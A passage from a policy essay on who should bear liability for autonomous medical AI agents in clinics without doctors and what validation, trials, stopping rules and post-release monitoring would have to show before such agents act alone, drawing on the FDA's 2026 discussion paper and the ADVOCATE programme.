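Patients in countries with few doctors often have little access to lawyers either. Kenya and Uganda both inherited English negligence law, so the man would face the same problems of proof there, probably with less money for experts.

Data protection laws offer patients another way to seek redress. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them. Consent is one of the exceptions, so a clinic could avoid the ban by having patients sign a form. Even then, a patient can ask for a new decision that is not purely automated, and anyone harmed by a breach of the act can claim compensation. Uganda's law of the same year also allows people to object to automated decisions.

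These laws were not written for clinics without doctors. A bank can ask an employee to reconsider a refused loan, but a clinic whose only health worker cannot read a heart tracing has nobody to check the agent's reading. The right to human review would help patients there only if the health ministry or the vendor paid for a remote doctor to answer requests.

### Making the developer pay

One proposal is to make developers liable for whatever their agents decide. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening program IDx-DR, says that it already takes responsibility for its system's output and that the AMA recommends the same for all developers of autonomous AI. The argument is good because the developer chose the design, holds the evidence and can correct the fault in every clinic at once.

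The injuries an agent causes have a cost whether or not its developer pays it, and without liability the patients bear it. The usual objection to making developers liable is that it would make agents too expensive or keep developers out of poor districts. Suppose an agent causes one injury that deserves compensation in every 20,000 consultations. If the average payment is $400,000, liability costs the developer $20 per consultation. If the average is $10,000, as it might be in a much poorer country, liability costs 50 cents per consultation, which is still many times the four cents per patient that Penda's model cost in Nairobi.

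A fairer objection is that the developer does not control the clinic and cannot repair a broken camera or make the hospital answer the phone. Courts can divide the damages between the developer and the clinic, but the patient should not have to work out the shares before getting any money. The developer could pay first and then recover the clinic's share.

### Compensation without proof of fault

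A no-fault fund would pay injured patients without having to establish who was careless. New Zealand compensates people for many treatment injuries this way. The United States has a similar fund for vaccine injuries, which it finances with a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. At the example's injury rate, charging 50 cents for each of a million consultations would raise $500,000, enough to pay 50 injured patients $10,000 each, before administrative costs.

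Critics say that a developer protected from lawsuits would have less reason to make its agent safe. But the fund could charge more to developers with poor safety records, and regulators could still suspend an agent. The fund would also have to separate harm caused by the agent from harm caused by the illness. The American vaccine programme makes a similar task easier by listing injuries that it presumes a vaccine caused if they appear within a set time. A fund for medical agents could instead list errors, such as clearing a patient whose tracing an independent panel finds clearly abnormal.

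In a village with no lawyer nearby, a fund of this kind would probably do more good than a better right to sue. Its staff would need to search clinic and hospital records for injured patients, because many would never learn that the agent had made a mistake.

### Licensing the software

The physician Eric Bressman has proposed licensing AI prescribers. A licence could require tests before use, continued monitoring and a public record of complaints, and a regulator could revoke it after a serious mistake.

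A state could license the company that runs the agent, as states already license pharmacies and hospitals. Washington's draft policy reflects the objection that only a person can hold a professional licence, because software has no career to lose and no money to compensate a patient. But the state could require the company to carry a minimum amount of insurance, preserve its records and name a physician with the power to switch the agent off. If the state suspended the licence, the company would lose its income from the agent, which gives it a strong reason to prevent further injuries.

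## What validation would have to show before an agent acts alone

Before licensing an agent, a state would have to decide how much evidence is enough. The most detailed official attempt at an answer is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026. The FDA calls it neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance only years later.

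### Two measures of risk

The FDA would grade each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence has four levels: giving information that doesn't direct the user to act, giving information that does, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. Harm ranges from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of how risk varies. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries a lot, although both are only advice. An agent that prescribed antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat would rank as less risky than one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

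Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its grade. The FDA would also count unnecessary emergency department visits as harm. The agency asks whether risk rises when a generalist uses the software instead of a specialist, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In a rural clinic, the user may be a nurse.

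The same function can belong in different places on this grid, depending on the patient and the setting. Prescribing an antibiotic is riskier for a patient on warfarin, and missing a heart attack is more dangerous far from a hospital. A regulator would therefore have to grade a task together with its exclusions and its setting, much as Liu and Liu's scope of practice does. Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, so a developer could place its agent correctly and still not know what to prove.

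### An exam and then patients

The FDA has in mind what it calls a competency-based approach, in which the evidence loosely follows a doctor's career, with an exam, practice in realistic conditions and continued checks. The exam, or benchmarking, would cover ten elements in four groups. The questions in the last column apply these elements to the rural clinic.

| Group | What the tests would cover | A question for the rural agent |
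|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the task, admitting uncertainty | Does it change its advice if the patient becomes breathless during the conversation? |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Does it ask about other medicines before it picks an antibiotic? |
| Generalisability | Consistency between runs and between groups of patients | Does it give the same advice to someone who speaks a local dialect? |
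| Agentic conduct | Planning, noticing failed tools, pausing for a human before an irreversible step | Does it notice that the X-ray never uploaded? |

Developers would have to test the finished product as patients will use it, not the underlying language model alone. This is sensible because information can be lost when one program passes it to another, even if each works well on its own. Those judging the agent's performance, including any language models used as judges, would have to be independent of the device's maker and the model's developer. This removes a conflict of interest, but a judge from another company may still miss the same errors as the agent. The FDA also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients.

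Clinical confirmation would follow. The FDA lists five approaches, in rising order of rigour: past cases with real patients' data, shadow mode (running the agent on live cases without its outputs affecting care), trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study, which could be randomised. Not every device would need a prospective study. Most of the strongest results for agents so far, including those of MIRA and AMIE, come from past cases and actors.

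### Less proof before release, more checks afterwards

Once a device is on the market, its maker could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians read a sample of cases, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. The FDA asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for such monitoring.

Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared and has lobbied for this trade since 2024, says that a study before release measures one version at one moment, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Both points are true, but monitoring catches a failure only after it has reached patients, and only if somebody learns what happened to them. A hospital in Boston would probably have a record of a patient who came back sicker, while a man who dies at home in a remote village may never appear in the data, so the trade is riskiest where agents might help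 most.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts the FDA will go through with it. The agency has said before that data collected after release could fill gaps in the earlier evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to allow this.

The FDA is already trying a limited version through TEMPO, a pilot it announced in December 2025 and opened to companies in January 2026. The pilot lets some digital devices, including those that use generative AI, reach patients before full authorisation. The agency agrees not to enforce certain requirements for the selected companies, which must collect and report data on how patients do. TEMPO covers a few groups of chronic conditions and works through a Medicare payment programme, so each patient has a care organisation that could notice a bad result. The pilot will therefore produce little evidence about clinics without such backup.

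The discussion paper also describes a confidential file that a language model's developer could give the FDA, covering the model's training data, known failures in healthcare and plans for updates. Other companies that use the model in their devices could refer to the file with permission. Submitting it would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so a device's maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

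The FDA asks whether agents need extra tests because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review, but it proposes no separate framework for them. The suggested pause before an irreversible step would be hard to arrange in a clinic with no doctor. Unless a remote doctor was always available, a developer that followed this suggestion could not let the agent authorize drugs such as clot-dissolvers.

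### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports grading devices on two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples. Without these, it argues, companies will describe similar products differently, and a small difference in wording could bring a much heavier burden.

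The Chamber also asks for tests of specific tasks and rejects the word "competency", because passing a set of tests does not show general, human-like competence. It is right, for the same reason one licence could not safely cover every medical task.

The Chamber is less convincing when it objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. It says risk depends on how an output leads to a clinical action, including whether a human reviews it and how qualified that person is. An autonomous agent in a village has no qualified reviewer, so by the Chamber's own test it carries more risk than the same software in a hospital.

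Doctors and hospitals were more concerned about who has to do the testing. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance because they think the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is clearly right for a small clinic, which has no staff who could run a benchmark. But a developer can't find out remotely whether the district hospital answers the phone, so some testing has to happen on site.

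The dispute over the FDA's powers predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after a meeting in November 2024, the device makers' group AdvaMed said the agency's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update them.

### What each stage can prove

In its list, the FDA does not specify the order in which a developer should use the approaches or when an agent should be allowed to act alone. A cautious developer would start with approaches that expose few patients to the agent, then expose more as the evidence improves.

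| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on local records and images | Whether the agent can read this clinic's X-rays | Whether it asks patients the right questions |
| Shadow mode | Whether it copes with live data and unselected patients | Whether patients would follow its advice |
| Supervised use | How patients respond, and how often a clinician stops it | What would happen with no clinician |
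| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better than with their present care | Rare harms |
| Limited autonomy | How often serious harm occurs in ordinary use | Whether another district would get the same result |
| Monitoring and revalidation | Whether performance has changed | Harm to patients whom nobody follows up |

Local tests are cheap and can rule an agent out before anyone runs a trial, for example if it misreads photographs from the clinic's camera. The correct diagnoses are hard to get, because a clinic that has never had a specialist has no specialist's diagnoses on file. The developer would have to pay remote specialists to read the same images, and would also have to follow some patients to find out what illness they had.

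Shadow mode also exposes the agent to the bad connections and half-finished records of a working day. But in a clinic with no doctor, the agent sees only what the nurse wrote down, so the test can't show whether it would have asked better questions.

Under supervision, the agent can ask its own questions while a clinician approves or stops each action. Researchers should count every stopped action as a failure of the agent, even though the patient was not harmed. Clinicians sometimes approve mistakes, so a second clinician also needs to read a sample of the approved cases without seeing the agent's advice. If the first clinician stops 2% of actions and the second finds that another 1% should not have gone ahead, the agent's failure rate is about 3%.

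The randomised trial has to test the agent acting alone, with a doctor on call for emergencies. A trial in which a doctor approves every decision tests the doctor and the agent together, so its result would not carry over to a clinic without a doctor.

### ADVOCATE's timetable

ADVOCATE, the US heart-failure programme, follows a similar order over 39 months. ARPA-H has an independent evaluator do the testing in the first two years and can drop teams after each evaluation.

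| Months | Test | What the agent must achieve, or what the trial measures |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | Simulated patients built from synthetic data | No worse than cardiologists, more than 85% of actions and of triage decisions appropriate, serious errors below 5% |
| 21 to 24 | People acting as patients, or real patients, with health records | No worse than cardiologists, more than 95% appropriate, serious errors below 3% |
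| 25 to 39 | Patients assigned at random to the agent or usual care | Hospital stays, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease, serious adverse events |

The independent evaluator is a clear improvement over using the company's own physicians, who produced Utah's first results. The last stage also measures patient outcomes, which few studies of these systems have done.

The evaluations would need to be large. Suppose an agent's true rate of serious errors is 2%. The evaluator would need about 1,600 cases to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3%. With 100 cases, an agent that met the target could easily fail by chance, and a worse one could pass.

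Another weakness of the timetable is that ARPA-H wants agents that can receive remote updates during the final trial, based on feedback from patients and clinicians. This is good for the patients in the trial, but the result will be an average across several versions, and few of those patients may have used the version that is finally sold. The trial's organisers could report results for each version separately, or allow only urgent safety fixes.

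### How many cases without harm

Even if no patient is seriously harmed during validation, the true rate of serious harm may be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. So if none of 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, an agent that treated 20,000 people a year would seriously harm 240 of them.

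The same limit applies to a perfect record in Utah's first phase, which covers 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs.

To exclude a serious harm rate above 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 patients with no serious harm. A fairly safe agent could still fail this test, since one that harms 1 patient in 3,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 cases without harm, and one that harms 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance. If one harm occurs, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of patients, and the developer needs about 4,700 patients instead.

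The calculation assumes that the patients resemble those the agent will treat later, and that somebody would have noticed the harm. If the clinic loses touch with a tenth of its patients, 3,000 cases become 2,700 at best. The result could be much worse than that suggests, since patients may have disappeared because they died or went elsewhere when they got sicker.

### The size of a trial

A non-inferiority trial needs more patients the smaller its margin, which is the largest shortfall that still counts as a pass. Suppose treatment fails in a proportion p of patients in both groups, and the margin is d. For an 80% chance of success and a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing an agent that is worse by the full margin, each group needs about

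n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

patients. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those two probabilities.

If 5% of treatments fail and the margin is one percentage point, each group needs about 7,450 patients, or 14,900 in all. Each group would need about 1,860 patients with a two-point margin and nearly 30,000 with a half-point margin.

The trial may have to be even larger. A nurse who has worked with the agent may treat later patients differently even without it, so randomizing whole clinics gives a cleaner comparison. But patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. With 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.02 between patients at the same clinic, the trial would need almost twice as many people, about 29,500 in 590 clinics. Few poor countries could run a trial that size for one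 agent, and none could repeat it for every new model.

### A specialist or the care people get

The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. Either comparison would make sense in a city, but where patients see no clinician, both would measure the device against care that they cannot get.

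Suppose treatment for an illness fails in 2% of patients who see a specialist, 5% of those the agent treats and 10% of those who get the district's present care. The agent would not pass a test that required it to match specialists, but it would halve the district's treatment failures. A regulator could approve it there but not in the capital, where patients can see specialists.

An agent that replaces very poor care should have to be better than that care, because an agent could be non-inferior to it and still be bad. Superiority is also easier to test here. Detecting a fall in failures from 10% to 5% takes only about 430 patients per group, or more if the trial assigns whole clinics instead of individual patients. If agents help the places with the least care as much as their supporters say, fairly small trials there should show it.

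A trial of that size would still provide little evidence about rare harm. If none of the 430 patients who used the agent were seriously harmed, the true rate could be as high as 0.7%, so a period of limited autonomy has to follow the trial.

A district that can pay for an agent may be able to pay for a remote doctor instead, so the trial should also include a third group treated by remote doctors if the network allows it. ADVOCATE compares its agents with cardiologists in the first two years and with usual care in the last stage. This is a good combination, although usual care there will often include a cardiologist.

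### Outcomes, subgroups and escalation

Agreement with a doctor is a poor main outcome, because the doctor may be wrong. For pneumonia, a trial could count deaths, hospital stays and people still ill after two weeks. It should also count unnecessary treatment and wasted journeys. For heart failure, two weeks is too short, and hospital stays can mislead because they may rise when the agent rightly sends in people whom nobody had examined before. Counting deaths helps distinguish such a rise from one caused by poor care, though deaths are rarer than hospital stays.

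The same people should follow up both groups in the same way. An agent that messages its patients every two days will record more problems than a clinic that never calls, so it could look worse even if its patients did no worse.

An average result can hide a group for whom the agent works badly. Suppose a tenth of the 14,900 patients in the large trial speak a minority language, about 745 in each trial arm. For them alone, the trial could rule out only differences larger than about 3.2 percentage points, compared with one point for all patients. Researchers can recruit more people from such groups, or the agent can work with them only under supervision until there is enough evidence. Supervision is safer, but where no supervisor is available, the people with the least evidence about them also wait longest for care.

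Emergencies need separate tests because they are rare. If 1% of patients have one, 3,000 patients will include about 30 emergencies. An agent that caught all 30 could still miss 10% of emergencies in the long run. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300 emergencies, which would take about 30,000 unselected patients. Developers therefore have to do most of this testing with recorded emergencies and actors, then check the results against real cases as they come in.

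The rest of the escalation chain is easier to test and probably fails more often. If the agent recognises 95% of emergencies, the hospital answers 80% of its calls and transport arrives for 70% of those patients, only 53% of people with an emergency would reach care. A health ministry could test the hospital with unannounced calls at night and at weekends, which would take a few hours' work. Until the hospital answers nearly all of them, improving the agent from 95% to 99% would get only about 2 more patients in every 100 to care.

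### When to stop

Limited autonomy should begin with one task in a few clinics, with written rules for stopping the agent. Some events should stop it at once, such as a death that an independent panel thinks the agent probably caused. For less clear-cut harms, the rules should set how many can occur before the agent is stopped.

Suppose the district accepts serious harm in 1 patient in 1,000 and suspends the agent if a fourth case occurs among the first 1,000 patients.

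| True rate of serious harm | Chance that the rule stops the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 5 in 1,000 | about 73% |

The rule rarely stops an acceptable agent, but it would fail to stop one that is five times as harmful more than a quarter of the time. Suspending the agent at the third case instead would catch the harmful agent about 88% of the time and wrongly stop the acceptable one about 8% of the time. This stricter rule is plainly better in a city with other doctors, but the 8% is a real drawback where a suspension leaves patients with a nurse and a phone number.

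Some people with pneumonia die even with excellent care, so the panel also has to compare the number of deaths with the number expected under present care. The trial measures that expected number, which is another reason to run it first.

### After the model changes

An agent's software may change within a month of passing every stage. Arnold & Porter explains that the FDA is considering options for such changes, ranging from a note in the maker's own records to authorisation before the change takes effect. A company could also get certain kinds of change approved in advance under a predetermined change control plan. Changes by the model's supplier are harder to control, and Innolitics has proposed rerunning a test every night to catch them.

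A new trial for each update would be impractical, but the company can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 stored cases and have clinicians read only those where the decisions differ. If 4% differ, clinicians have 120 cases to read, which takes six hours at three minutes each. The company can then run the new version in shadow mode and release it to a few clinics before the rest. It should keep the stored cases secret and replace some of them regularly, so that the agent does not improve only on those cases.

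Stored cases cannot show whether a new version of the agent asks worse questions, because the answers are already in the file. If an update changes how the agent talks to patients, the company should repeat the tests with actors and the period of supervision. If an update changes which tasks the agent performs, the company needs to run a new trial.

Random checks have to continue between updates, since the patients and the clinic can change even if the software does not. If clinicians read 100 randomly chosen cases a week and the share of unsafe decisions doubles from 2% to 4%, they would need about a month to distinguish the increase from chance. By then, an agent treating 20,000 people a day would have made roughly 12,000 additional unsafe decisions. A widely used agent therefore needs a much larger sample, or automatic alerts for the most dangerous kinds of mistake.

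### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

Choosing the margin means deciding how many additional treatment failures are acceptable in exchange for faster care. A statistician can calculate how large a trial a given margin requires, but no formula can make that decision. In a district where agents treat 100,000 people a year, a margin of one percentage point permits up to 1,000 additional failures each year.

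A public body in the country concerned, with members from the districts where the agent would work, is probably the best choice to set the trial's non-inferiority margins, and it should publish them before anyone sees the results. The developer should not set them, because looser margins make its trial smaller and its product more likely to pass. Specialists in the capital are not ideal either, since they neither bear the risk of a bad agent nor go without care if the margins are too strict.

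That body would also need to know how much harm current care does, which most districts have never measured. Recording what happens to patients for a few months before the agent is deployed would give it an estimate.

### Whether the proof takes too long

Supporters of early autonomy object that this testing prolongs the shortage. If an agent would reduce treatment failures from 10% to 5% in a district that treats 10,000 people a year, it could have prevented 500 failures during each year of waiting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns the FDA that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

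But nobody knows the 5% figure before the trial. The Nairobi trial found no clear benefit from a tool that reviewers of the notes had rated highly. If an agent instead raised failures from 10% to 12%, releasing it early would cause 200 more failures a year in the same district, and without a comparison group the district might never find out.

The objection is right about some of the demands. A trial with 14,900 patients makes no sense for an agent that books follow-up tests, and comparing an agent with specialists whom patients cannot get to see would keep it out of the places that need it. Repeating the whole sequence in every district would also be wasteful. A second district with similar patients and equipment could rely on the first one's trial and do only the local tests, a short period of supervision and the test calls to the hospital.

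The trial need not delay anyone much. A health ministry could rarely equip all its clinics at once, so some patients would have to wait anyway. If it has 60 clinics and can equip 20 each quarter, it could draw lots for the order. Each quarter, researchers would compare the clinics that have the agent with those still waiting, during the same season and with the same diseases circulating. Every clinic would get the agent within nine months if it worked, and the ministry could stop before equipping the last 20 if it did harm.
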